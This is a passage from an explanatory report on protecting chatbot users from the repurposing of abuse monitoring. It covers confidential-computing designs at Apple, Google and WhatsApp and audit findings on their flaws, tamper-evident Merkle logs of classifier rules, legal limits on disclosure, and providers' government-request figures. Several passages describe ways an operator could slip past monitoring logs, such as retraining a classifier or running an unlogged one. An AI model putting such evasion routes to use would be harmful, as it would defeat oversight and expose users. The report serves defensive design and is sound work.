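Recorder's system protects text that Google's servers would not otherwise receive. A chatbot's prompts reach the provider's servers anyway, so to keep them from its own staff, the provider would have to run the chatbot's model in protected hardware too. Apple, Google and Meta do this for some of their AI features:

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | WhatsApp Private Processing |
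|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the device | Gemini features that use personal data from the phone | Summaries of messages |
| Hardware | Apple's chips, and since 2026 Intel and Nvidia chips at Google | AMD processors and Google's TPUs | AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips |
| What outsiders can inspect | The programs, source code of key parts, and a test copy | Hashes of the programs | Some server software, though rebuilding it exactly remains difficult |

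All three try to hide who sent a request. If an operator can't tell which requests come from a union organiser, it can't single them out and send them to a compromised server. Apple uses relays run by Fastly and Cloudflare to remove the sender's network address. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that if these companies colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and direct the request to a compromised server. Users therefore place part of their trust in the relay companies instead of Apple.

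#### Apple

Apple offers outsiders the most to examine. It has published a security guide and a virtual research environment in which anyone with a suitable Mac can install and test the server software. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also describes rewards for finding flaws, including those that require physical or internal access.

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that the core security model stays the same, including stateless computation (keeping no user data after answering) and no privileged access for administrators. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company does not rely solely on TEEs to stop attacks from outside the protected virtual machine. It also applies its transparency rules to the surrounding software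 and keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in use. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says Google and Apple built an open-source version of that surrounding software for inspection.

In Apple's own data centres, Apple designs the chip, writes the software and owns the building, so an attestation is largely Apple vouching for itself. Control is divided at Google, where Apple sets the software rules, Google holds the machines, and Intel and Nvidia make the main processors.

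Independent checks of the new arrangement were still limited in mid-2026. InfoQ (2026) described the arrangement as a preview, with an updated security guide planned for later in the year. In Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined management's claims about the controls used to set up the system's servers. The examination covers the year to 30 April 2026, which ended before Apple announced the expansion.

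#### Google

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on the company's TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that administrators can't reach user data even in an emergency, and that the system discards the data when the session ends. Google publishes a hash of each program before running it. A hash would reveal that the software had changed, but not what the new version does. As of November 2025, Google checked the attestations internally and planned to let outside experts inspect them, but had not yet done so.

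The security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system. In the firm's report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found strong protection against rogue employees. They concluded that the design limits the exposure of user data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

Anderson and colleagues also explain how Google could copy users' requests. Borg Prime, which manages tasks across Google's network, issues the tokens that allow servers to handle private data. If Google made Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server, that server could copy every request elsewhere. The relays would then be the only obstacle to targeting a particular person. The researchers also found that precise timing might identify users behind the relays, though they rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that the large number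 of simultaneous users makes it even harder.

Private AI Compute comes close to preventing reuse by an engineer acting alone, but it doesn't stop reuse by management. In the version that NCC Group reviewed, outsiders had no reliable way to detect such reuse.

#### WhatsApp

The security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's system before its launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Several would have let an attacker read messages while the attestation still looked valid. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four:

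- The server loaded some settings after the TEE had computed the program's hash. An insider at Meta could have used one to load extra code that recorded every message.
- The hash also left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware. A malicious hypervisor could have invented a device with access to the protected memory.
- The phone trusted the server's own report of which security updates it had installed, so a server with old, vulnerable firmware could have claimed to be up to date.
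- An attestation contained nothing that tied it to a particular connection. Someone who broke into a TEE once could have reused the stolen attestation and keys indefinitely on a fake server.

Meta fixed all four flaws. Of the 28 issues, it resolved 16 fully and four partly, and deliberately left eight minor ones open. Trail of Bits considers these implementation mistakes rather than basic flaws in TEEs, but expects other companies to make them too. The audit also shows that publishing the main program isn't enough, because the first flaw would have let an insider repurpose the system without changing any code the attestation covered.

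### Catching misuse without seeing the user

These designs make abuse monitoring harder. In Google's system, a component called the AI Safety Modules checks each answer inside a TEE for compliance with Google's policies and for copyrighted material. A separate server limits how many requests each device can make and issues anonymous tokens, so requests don't include the user's identity. Google can therefore block an answer, but it can't identify an account to ban or compare the request with earlier ones from the same user.

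Apple's commitments to keep no user data and to make individual users impossible to target have the same effect. Trail of Bits' account of the WhatsApp audit doesn't mention abuse monitoring. A feature that summarises a person's own messages probably needs less monitoring than a general chatbot that can write hacking tools.

A provider that runs its chatbot inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) could run its monitoring there as well. The monitoring program would need to store each account's recent requests and send out a flag when it detected an attack. Attestation could prove which classifier was running if the hash included the classifier's weights. But the operator could update the classifier so that the same flags also reported strike organisers. Outsiders would see that the weights had changed, but not what the new classifier was trained to detect.

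### When the operator owns the machine

TEEs protect well against software on the same server, but less well against someone who can open the machine. Trail of Bits points to recently published physical attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP and on Intel's SGX and TDX, the technologies behind most of the systems described here. In attacks made public in autumn 2025, researchers placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory and intercepted the encrypted traffic. The parts cost less than $1,000. Some teams recovered the keys that processors use to sign attestations. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

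That answer is reasonable for a company renting a server in a guarded data centre, where the likely attacker is a stranger. It is much less reassuring when users want protection from the operator, who can take a server off the rack and work on it for months. Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks from Google's design because such attacks require great sophistication and have no known mitigation. The low cost of the newer attacks weakens the first reason, and an operator the size of Google would have the skill anyway.

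An operator with a stolen signing key could run a modified program outside any TEE and sign a statement that it was the published one. Phones would accept the statement, and the public log would look normal. In Recorder's system, a fake processing program could also request the keys to stored transcripts from the key service, so the attack could reach old data until those keys expired. The system would then neither prevent the reuse nor make it visible to outsiders. There is no evidence that Google, Apple or Meta has done this, and it would require a deliberate decision and the silence of the engineers involved.

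Some companies limit which machines their systems accept. Meta restricted which processors WhatsApp's system trusts and published the identities of approved servers in external logs. This can stop an outsider from impersonating Meta with a signing key extracted from a used server they bought. Apple's hardware ledger addresses a similar risk. Neither company's measures stop the owner of an approved machine from tampering with it. Apple's use of Google's data centres protects better against such tampering, since Apple would need Google's help to open a server.

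Zero-trust aggregation would keep individual reports encrypted even if an operator broke into every TEE, but no comparable protection exists yet for chatbots. Anderson and colleagues estimate that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the tasks this kind of cryptography can handle, so for now chatbots have to process prompts unencrypted on chips that users don't own.

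## Tamper-evident logs of monitoring rules and classifier changes

A provider that runs its chatbot on ordinary servers can't prove which classifier processes the prompts. It can still record its monitoring rules in a tamper-evident log, an append-only record in which anyone who checks can detect later changes or deletions. Google already uses such a log for the programs that process Recorder transcripts. A provider that logged its monitoring rules could still add a category for talk of strikes, but once the category was in the log, nobody could later deny that it had existed.

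### From a hash chain to a tree

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry gets a hash computed from its own text and the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Suppose the third entry sets the threshold of a hacking classifier at 0.8, and someone later changes it to 0.6. The edit changes h₃, which changes h₄, and so on to the end of the chain. Anyone who saved the latest hash before the edit will find that it no longer matches.

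If the operator deletes the last ten entries of a hash chain, the remaining entries still form a valid chain, so the chain alone can't reveal the deletion. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a filter for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, acknowledges that its own log has this weakness. Its check detects edited or reordered entries but accepts a chain whose end is missing. To detect the missing entries, someone outside the operator's organization has to hold a recent hash.

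Hash chains are also slow to check. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) estimated that proving one randomly chosen entry in a chain of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data. Their own log, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

The tree is a Merkle tree. Suppose a provider's monitoring log has these eight entries:

1. Category list: weapons, hacking, fraud
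2. Rule text for weapons
3. Rule text for hacking
4. Fingerprint (hash) of the classifier's weights
5. Thresholds
6. Approval of entries 1 to 5
7. Category list: weapons, hacking, fraud, protest organising
8. Fingerprint of the retrained classifier

The log hashes each entry, then hashes neighbours together until only one hash, the root, is left:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h |
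| Pairs | ab, cd, ef, gh |
| Fours | abcd, efgh |
| Root | abcdefgh |

Here ab stands for H(a ‖ b), abcd for H(ab ‖ cd), and so on. The operator signs the root and publishes it. Real logs hash entries slightly differently from pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For entry 7, the operator supplies three hashes: h, ef and abcd. A checker who has the text of the entry then works upwards:

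1. Hash the text to get g.
2. Combine g with h to get gh.
3. Combine ef with gh to get efgh.
4. Combine abcd with efgh and compare the result with the signed root.

The proof needs one hash for each level below the root. Doubling the number of entries adds one level, so the proof for a log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries needs only twenty hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The checker never sees the other entries.

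A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a newspaper saved the root when the log had six entries. The operator now supplies abcd, ef and gh, and the newspaper checks two equations:

old root = H(abcd ‖ ef)

new root = H(abcd ‖ H(ef ‖ gh))

If both equations hold, the first six entries have not changed. If the operator had rewritten the rule on hacking in the meantime, abcd would be different, and nobody knows a practical way to find hashes that would still satisfy both equations. This proof takes at most 21 hashes for a log of about a million entries.

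A tamper-evident log needs little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 entries a second on one processor core. The operator in the earlier examples receives 10 million conversations a day, or about 116 a second, so it could log an entry for every conversation, and its rules change far less often than that.

### What Certificate Transparency does

The web already depends on such logs. When a browser connects to a bank, a certificate vouches that the site belongs to the bank. The companies that issue certificates, called certification authorities, sometimes issue one to the wrong party. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental specification, describe how public logs expose this:

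1. The authority submits each certificate to a log.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.
3. Browsers can refuse a certificate that comes without a timestamp.
4. Programs called monitors download every new entry. They alert the bank if somebody has obtained a certificate in its name.

The log gives the bank a chance to discover a bad certificate, but it does not stop an authority from issuing one. Authorities log their certificates because browsers refuse unlogged ones, which makes those certificates worthless to customers. The main weakness of any log of monitoring rules is that nothing equivalent to the browser rejects unlogged rules.

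### Two versions of one log

Suppose a provider's servers load only classifiers that appear in the log. The provider could still run a protest classifier unnoticed by giving its servers a log that includes the classifier and showing the public one that doesn't. Each version would pass every check described so far. Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest log operator can get round their checks in this way, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

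Readers could expose the trick by comparing the roots they have received, but they don't know whom to compare with, so witnesses do this for them. A witness is an independent organisation that remembers the last root it signed for each log. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that the witness asks for a consistency proof from that root to the new one and signs only if the proof is valid. A witness that has signed the public version can't sign the version with the protest classifier, because neither continues the other.

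The provider might then use different witnesses for each version, so everyone who relies on the log should require several signatures. If a valid root needs signatures from *q* of *n* witnesses, any two valid roots share at least 2*q* − *n* signers. One dishonest witness is therefore enough to support two versions when three of five must sign, but three would have to cheat when four of five must sign.

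The stricter rule makes the system less reliable. If two of the five witnesses are offline, no new root is valid, so the provider can't release an urgent correction to a faulty classifier. The provider will want an emergency procedure, which it could also easily use to avoid the witnesses.

Independent operators are also scarce. The transparency.dev post describes a network of 15 purpose-built devices with custodians around the world, but one team, TrustFabric, operates all of them. This creates the same problem as key holders who share an employer. The post calls for more independent operators.

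Witnesses don't read the entries, so somebody else has to examine the rules. A witness would sign a root that includes "protest organising" as readily as one that includes a spelling correction.

### What the log should record

Slides from transparency.dev list three questions for the designer of any log: what the entries are, who can add them, and who monitors them. For AI monitoring, the entries would have to cover every change that makes one of the four kinds of repurposing possible:

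| Item | What the entry holds | Reuse it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Full text and start date | A wider definition of a forbidden subject |
| Categories | The complete list, including categories that are only counted | A new target |
| Classifiers | A hash of the weights, code and settings | A swapped or retrained model |
| Thresholds | The scores that trigger a flag, a block or a review | A lower bar that catches more people |
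| Queries over stored data | The question, the filter, the period and who asked | A search for strike organisers |
| Accesses | The time, the reader's role, the reason and the number of conversations | Browsing out of curiosity |
| Disclosures | The type of recipient, the legal basis and the number of accounts | A new recipient |
| Approvals | Who approved which entry, identified by its hash | A reuse that one manager ordered alone |

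For a tool like Clio, the query is the facet question and the filter that selects the conversations. The log entry should also record which version of the tool ran and where its results went. The hash should cover the tool's settings, because the WhatsApp audit found that a setting outside the hash can change what a program does.

The log should hold the full text of each rule, because operators' descriptions of their changes are unreliable. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks, which state how a company will handle dangerous capabilities, with the companies' accounts of what they had changed. It covered 392 material changes in eight revisions. For 64% of them, readers could not tell from the company's account what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the account contained no hint of the change. Changes that weakened a commitment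 were harder to identify than changes that strengthened one (70% against 52%). In one case, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold and described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

These percentages are rough because language models did much of the coding and no human other than Zhu checked it independently. They also come from safety frameworks, not monitoring rules. But the probable cause of the omissions applies to both, since people who summarise a revision describe what they meant to do and leave out smaller changes. Zhu also traced a revision for which Anthropic had published a marked-up copy. The copy showed all five material changes, while the written accounts published with it left out two. If a monitoring log contains full texts, anyone can use software to produce a marked-up copy.

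### Access records need a log of their own

A public log entry stating that staff had opened three conversations from a newspaper's account for a police investigation could expose the newspaper's source or warn a suspect. Certificate Transparency logs have a milder form of this problem because they reveal the names of websites their owners have not yet announced.

A provider could therefore keep detailed access records in a restricted log and publish only the log's signed roots and some monthly totals. Auditors would read the details, and each customer could see the entries about its own data, as in Anthropic's Access Transparency. Because the roots are public, the provider couldn't rewrite the records before an audit without being detected.

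Replacing account names with hashes would not make the detailed log safe to publish, because anyone with a list of email addresses could hash them all and look for matches. Adding a long random value to each entry before hashing prevents this, provided the value stays secret.

An append-only log can still allow deletion, which matters for records about people. Crosby and Wallach's design lets an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule, such as a two-year limit, and prove that it has deleted nothing else.

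### A silent "protest organising" category

Suppose the provider with the eight-entry log wants to find people organising protests without announcing it. Its servers load a classifier only if it comes with an inclusion proof and four witness signatures. A digital rights group runs a program that reads the log every hour.

| When | What happens | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Staff submit entries 7 and 8 | The provider's staff |
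| 09:01 | Four witnesses sign the new root | Anyone who reads the log |
| 09:05 | The servers load the new classifier and start flagging | Nobody outside sees the flags |
| 10:00 | The group's program compares the category lists and raises an alert | The group |
| Monday afternoon | The group publishes entry 7 with its proof and the signed root | The public |
| Friday | The provider withdraws the category in entry 9 | Anyone, and entries 7 and 8 remain |

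The provider can't dismiss entry 7 as a forgery, because its own signature is on the root. But the classifier has already been flagging people for four days, and the log does nothing for them. If the servers accepted new categories only after they had been in the log for a week, the group could object before anyone was flagged. Urgent changes would need an exception, perhaps one that lapses after a few days unless the provider publicly renews it.

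Copying Certificate Transparency exactly would make matters worse, because a certificate in that system can be in use for up to twice the promised period before it becomes visible. With a period of 24 hours, the protest classifier could have run for two days before the entries had to appear. A monitoring log can avoid this delay. Rekor, the log that Google uses for Recorder, now returns an inclusion proof within a few seconds, according to *Rekor v2 GA* by Sigstore, the project that runs the log.

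A provider that wanted to hide the category has several other options:

- It could delete entries 7 and 8 afterwards. This fails, because it can't produce a consistency proof for the root that the group saved on Monday.
- It could call the category "civic integrity". The program would still notice a new category, but somebody would have to read the rule to understand it.
- It could leave the list alone and widen the rule for violent extremism to include blocking roads. A comparison of the full texts shows this, if the texts are public.
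- It could retrain the hacking classifier to flag protests too. The log then shows a new fingerprint, which looks like any other update.
- It could run a second classifier and never log it. The log shows nothing.

### What a fingerprint can't show

Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so outsiders can't tell from the hash whether a change was large or small. A provider that retrains its classifier weekly will log 52 hashes a year, and outsiders can't use them to identify which change matters.

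Fingerprints are still useful as evidence. If an auditor or a court obtains the weights a year later, it can check that they match the fingerprint from the week of the protests and test them on sentences about marches and roadblocks. The provider can't substitute an altered model, because its fingerprint wouldn't match. This only works if the old weights still exist, so the log's rules should require the provider to keep them.

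An auditor could also run a fixed set of test prompts on each new classifier and log the results next to the fingerprint. This would probably catch a classifier that had started flagging ordinary talk of protests, but not a function hidden as carefully as the face recognition in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

### The classifier that isn't in the log

A more serious gap is that the proofs show nobody has altered or removed an entry, but not that the provider submitted every event. Crosby and Wallach explicitly assume that whoever runs the log is untrusted, but that the parties submitting events do so correctly. In a monitoring log, the provider submits the events, and it is also the party outsiders want to check.

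Certificate Transparency protects users from unlogged certificates because browsers reject them. No comparable check stops an AI provider from running a second, unlogged classifier. That classifier can read a copy of each prompt and write its flags to a separate table without changing the answer the user gets.

The log is complete only if the operator makes logging a condition of access. A key service can withhold decryption keys from any program that isn't in the log, as Google's does for Recorder transcripts, and use attestation from protected hardware to identify the program. For staff access, the device that holds the keys can write a log entry before it decrypts anything, the same order as in Shiina and colleagues' ledger. Both methods fail if prompts also pass unencrypted through an ordinary server, where an unlogged program can copy them.

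Without these controls, the log works as a public promise that the list is complete. If an employee leaked a classifier whose fingerprint wasn't in the log, or an internal report with a category that wasn't on the list, outsiders could show that the provider had concealed it. With no log, the same leak would show only that the provider ran a classifier it had never mentioned. But exposing the concealment depends on a leak, and few people may know about an unlogged classifier.

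### A log that nobody reads

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, learned this lesson with Certificate Transparency. It runs 1.1.1.1, a service that translates website names into network addresses. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a certification authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Other people alerted Cloudflare through a public mailing list and its own channel for reporting security flaws. Cloudflare had no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

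Cloudflare runs transparency logs itself and had good reason to watch for certificates issued for its own addresses. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* reports that the company admitted, "We failed three times." Its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses. It had not built good enough filters for the alerts it could have received, and there were too many certificates to review by hand. It also had not turned on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy.

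Companies check certificate logs for certificates in their own names, but an AI monitoring log would have fewer regular readers, because a new category affects millions of users only a little and none of them has much reason to check. A builder should therefore name and fund at least one outside monitor. It should also keep rule changes, which may number a few a week, separate from access records, which may number thousands a day. Each entry needs a fixed format so that software can detect a new category without a person reading everything.

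Crosby and Wallach are stricter. By their definition, a log is not tamper-evident if the operator knows that nobody will check a certain entry, because it can then tamper with that entry unnoticed. An operator whose log has gone unread for a year can infer that tampering would probably go undetected.

### Publishing rules without helping evaders

A spammer who knows a limit can stay just below it, so providers have a good reason to keep some rules secret, as Anthropic does with Clio's cluster numbers. Readers might also learn something dangerous from some weapons rules, because the rules list what the classifier looks for.

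Secrecy about a classifier's details helps more when it flags requests silently than when it openly blocks them. Attackers can find a blocking classifier's threshold by sending variations of a request and seeing which get through, so publishing the threshold gives away little. Silent flagging gives them no such feedback, but users can't notice it either, so this is where they most need a log.

One answer is to commit to the rule now and reveal it later. The provider publishes

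c = H(r ‖ rule text)

where *r* is a long random number that it keeps to itself. Without *r*, an evader could guess a short rule by hashing every likely threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. Six months later, the provider publishes *r* and the text, and anyone can check that they produce *c*. It can't substitute a more presentable rule, because it would have to find a second text with the same hash. Each entry should state its reveal date, so that monitors can list the rules that are overdue.

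This would expose a "protest organising" category about six months after the protests. If someone wants a category for only one election or strike, that is too late to prevent harm, although a manager who knows the rule will become public may hesitate to approve it.

Cleared auditors can read the rules immediately, under a duty of confidentiality. If their contract forbids them to disclose problems they find, they can only complain to the provider or resign. The contract could instead allow them to add one signed sentence to the log, such as "the rule in entry 7 does not fit its published category", without revealing the rule. Users would have to trust the auditors, whom the provider probably chooses and pays.

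The provider could also publish the categories and keep the details secret. This seems the best place to start. Usage policies already tell customers which subjects are off limits, so publishing a list such as "weapons, hacking, fraud" doesn't help evaders, but it would let outsiders notice "protest organising" as soon as it was added. However, someone could still broaden a category by changing its secret definition, for example by rewriting "violent extremism" to cover a sit-in.

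The three methods work better together. A public category list exposes a new target immediately, an auditor checks within days whether the secret text fits its category, and the later reveal lets everyone check the auditor. Rules too dangerous ever to publish, such as those containing details about biological weapons, would have to stay with the auditors. The provider should log the number of these rules, because otherwise it could use this exception to keep most of its rules secret.

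### Logs for AI systems in 2025 and 2026

As of late 2026, no AI provider appears to publish a tamper-evident log of its monitoring rules. The closest survey, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), examined the public documentation and interfaces of nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. None linked its content policy to a particular model version, and none let outsiders verify that the system it served was the one it had evaluated. The survey did not look specifically for tamper-evident logs, and one author did the scoring, though the other audited the evidence.

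Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change to a safety classifier as a silent update even if the model stays the same. They propose requiring providers to log a disclosure within a fixed period of any change to classifiers, system prompts or several other components. They also found that Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. The kind of hash a monitoring log needs is therefore already in commercial use, although Replicate uses it for models and not for monitoring.

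Much of the other software needed already exists too. Software developers use Sigstore to sign their releases and record the signatures in its log, Rekor. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists the signing of AI models in NVIDIA's catalogue as a July 2025 adoption of the project. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that one of the company's tools records its signatures in Rekor by default, so that nobody can hide a signature after making it. A provider could record each classifier's fingerprint in the same way. Sigstore also offers a program for monitoring the log, but it released the new version of Rekor without built-in witnesses, which it promised for "soon".

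Most proposals for AI logs in 2026 concern what AI agents do. *Right to History* (2026) applies Certificate Transparency's methods to agents' actions on a computer, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) stores evidence of an agent's steps on a blockchain. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for working out which agent caused a bad outcome, mentions a draft internet standard for hash-chained records of agents' activity. Such logs could help investigate an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but they also record users' tasks, so an operator could search them for strike organisers.

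*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) comes closer to a log of monitoring rules. It proposes a durable receipt for each decision an AI system makes under a policy, with the policy identified on the receipt. If a provider gave users this receipt whenever it blocked a request, they could check the policy against a public log to confirm that the provider had published it. But the proposal describes a local record, not the public log this check would need. A provider that flagged people without telling them would also have no reason to send them receipts.

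Outsiders can keep a record of public rules without the provider's help. Zhu collected every available version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and stored a hash of each file. Nine files had changed at the same web address or under the same version label, two of them materially. Anthropic had also published a list of changes to its compliance framework while withdrawing the three earlier versions, so nobody could check the list against them. Such an archive would work equally well for usage policies and retention terms, but it can't include rules the provider has never published.

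## Contracts, laws and government demands

A tamper-evident log can show that an operator changed its monitoring rules, but only a court, a regulator or a customer with a contract can make the operator change them back. Contracts and laws restrain management, which internal access rules do not. Governments can also use the law to demand data that monitoring has collected, and sometimes to require new monitoring.

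### Purpose limitation in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains a rule against repurposing. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists what the organisation must consider when it judges a new purpose:

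1. any link between the old purpose and the new one
2. the context of the collection, especially the organisation's relationship with the people concerned
3. the nature of the data, especially sensitive kinds such as health, political opinions or trade union membership
4. the possible consequences for those people
5. safeguards such as encryption

A provider that kept chats to detect hacking and then searched them for strike organisers would do badly on the first four. Using the same flagged chats to correct the hacking classifier would probably pass. The operator makes this assessment itself, and a regulator may disagree only years later. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

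The rule has several exceptions. People can consent to the new purpose. A national or EU law can authorise it for aims such as public security, even if the operator could not justify it alone, provided the law is necessary and proportionate. Research and statistics count as compatible purposes if the operator applies suitable safeguards. However, according to one of the GDPR's explanatory recitals, nobody may use statistical results, or the data behind them, to support decisions about particular people. An operator that justified a Clio run as statistics therefore couldn't rely on that exception to ban accounts.

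Broadly worded purposes weaken the rule more than its exceptions do. European regulators warned in 2013 that a purpose such as "IT-security" is usually too vague without further detail. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists purposes such as preventing misuse, "including by monitoring any Content", and protecting the safety or property of users, OpenAI or third parties. These purposes cover reporting a planned shooting to the police, and might also cover reporting a planned factory occupation.

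### What US law permits and requires

The United States has no general federal equivalent of purpose limitation. The main statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), which restricts companies' access to users' communications but has wide exceptions. A provider may monitor with users' consent, in the ordinary course of business, or to protect its own rights and property (de Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*). Companies usually rely on their privacy policies to claim consent, and lawyers often question whether that is enough.

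A provider may give chats to the authorities without a court order if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The statute does not require it to do so. Providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material that they discover, but they have no duty to look for it.

That distinction matters under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. De Mello Barreto notes that appeals courts have upheld the reporting duty because providers remain free not to search. If Congress ordered them to search every chat for talk of violence, users would have a much stronger constitutional objection. But when the duty covers only reporting, a company can avoid making reports by not searching.

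Police generally need a search warrant to obtain the content of chats. A judge must find probable cause, and the warrant must specify what they may search. They can obtain names, email addresses and payment details with a subpoena, which requires no finding of probable cause.

EFF, a US digital rights group, wants providers to enforce the warrant requirement strictly. It is particularly concerned about "reverse" warrants, which require a company to identify people from a place or a phrase, such as every user who typed "strike". EFF asks companies to fight bulk orders in court, warn users before complying with any demand, and publish how many demands they receive, with bulk orders counted separately. The argument is strong because a reverse warrant searches everybody's chats to find a few suspects. EFF also notes that Google complied with such warrants for location data for years before making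 it technically difficult or impossible to provide that data in bulk.

The case law is not fully settled, although EFF regards the constitutional rule as already clear. Older Supreme Court decisions gave people little protection for information they voluntarily handed to a third party, such as a bank. An appeals court protected emails held by a provider in 2010, and the Supreme Court protected mobile phone location records in *Carpenter* (2018). According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the Court extended this protection in *Chatrie* (June 2026) to location history covering even a short period. None of these cases concerned chatbots. De Mello Barreto thinks the intimacy of chats favours protection, but the fact that people type their prompts deliberately counts against it.

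A warrant rule also doesn't cover every way the government can obtain data. US agencies buy location and browsing data from commercial brokers and maintain that they need no warrant to do so. Just Security cites a 2020 report that US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. A provider's promise not to sell chats is a procedural safeguard against such purchases.

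Investigators can also get conversations without going through the provider. In early 2026 a federal judge ruled that prosecutors could have a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude, even though he had used them to prepare for talks with his lawyers. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* reports that federal agents had seized his devices and that Anthropic had shared nothing.

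### What the published figures cover

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for user data. The table uses OpenAI's reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's fourth report. The figures in brackets show how many requests led the company to disclose data.

| Company and period | Account details | Chats and files | Emergencies |
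|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for chats and files grew elevenfold in 18 months, though they remain few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed the content of 84 accounts. It disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests, which suggests that it does not simply accept an agency's claim of urgency.

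Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data on 29 accounts. Under US law, an agency seeking a warrant can ask a provider to keep a user's data for 90 days. Such a request suspends deletion for particular accounts, as the order in the New York Times case did for nearly all users.

The figures are incomplete. US law allows companies to report national security demands only in ranges. OpenAI reported 0–249 for the second half of 2025, so it could have received none. Anthropic publishes its range after a one-year delay, and reported 0–99 for 2024. EFF wants companies to list bulk orders separately from ordinary ones, but neither company's table does. The tables also count requests from governments, not the times a company contacts the police on its own initiative.

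Legally required reports far outnumber government requests. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the total number of government requests it listed for that period.

### A privacy policy revised in 2026

On 8 June 2026 Anthropic published a new privacy policy for its consumer products, and the policy took effect a month later. The earlier *Privacy Policy* (2025) allowed the company to disclose data if it decided this was necessary to protect anyone's health and safety, or "as otherwise permitted" by law.

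A side-by-side comparison by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, shows that the new clause names law enforcement. Anthropic may share personal data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, to address fraud or other illegal activity, or to enforce its terms. The revision also added two purposes for using data: protecting people's safety and conducting research on topics such as AI's effects on society.

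Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarises the disclosure changes as having "added clarity around when data may be shared with third parties". That is partly fair, because the old catch-all was so broad that the new clause may permit little more. But a customer who read only the summary would not learn that the policy now mentions the police or harm to property. Zhu found the same kind of omission in companies' accounts of their safety frameworks.

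The summary also does not limit the new disclosure clause to new or resumed chats, whereas Anthropic's 2025 change on model training applied only to those. Under Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), users had to choose a training setting after 8 October of that year to keep using Claude. Customers who dislike new terms can usually only leave, which does not retrieve any data the operator has already disclosed.

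If the company is sold, the same data can pass to a new owner. In its April 2026 policy for South Korea, OpenAI (2026) reserves the right to show personal data to counterparties while they examine a deal, and to transfer it to a successor "along with other assets". Bidders who don't buy the company might therefore see some of it. Anthropic's policy also allows disclosure in a merger or bankruptcy.

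In Europe, the buyer must respect the purposes for which the data was originally collected. US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if the bankrupt company's policy had promised not to transfer it, but the policies discussed here allow transfers. The new owner can then revise the terms, as the old one could. Encrypting the archive does not protect users from a buyer who also obtains the keys. The buyer cannot obtain text that the seller had already deleted.

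### Tumbler Ridge

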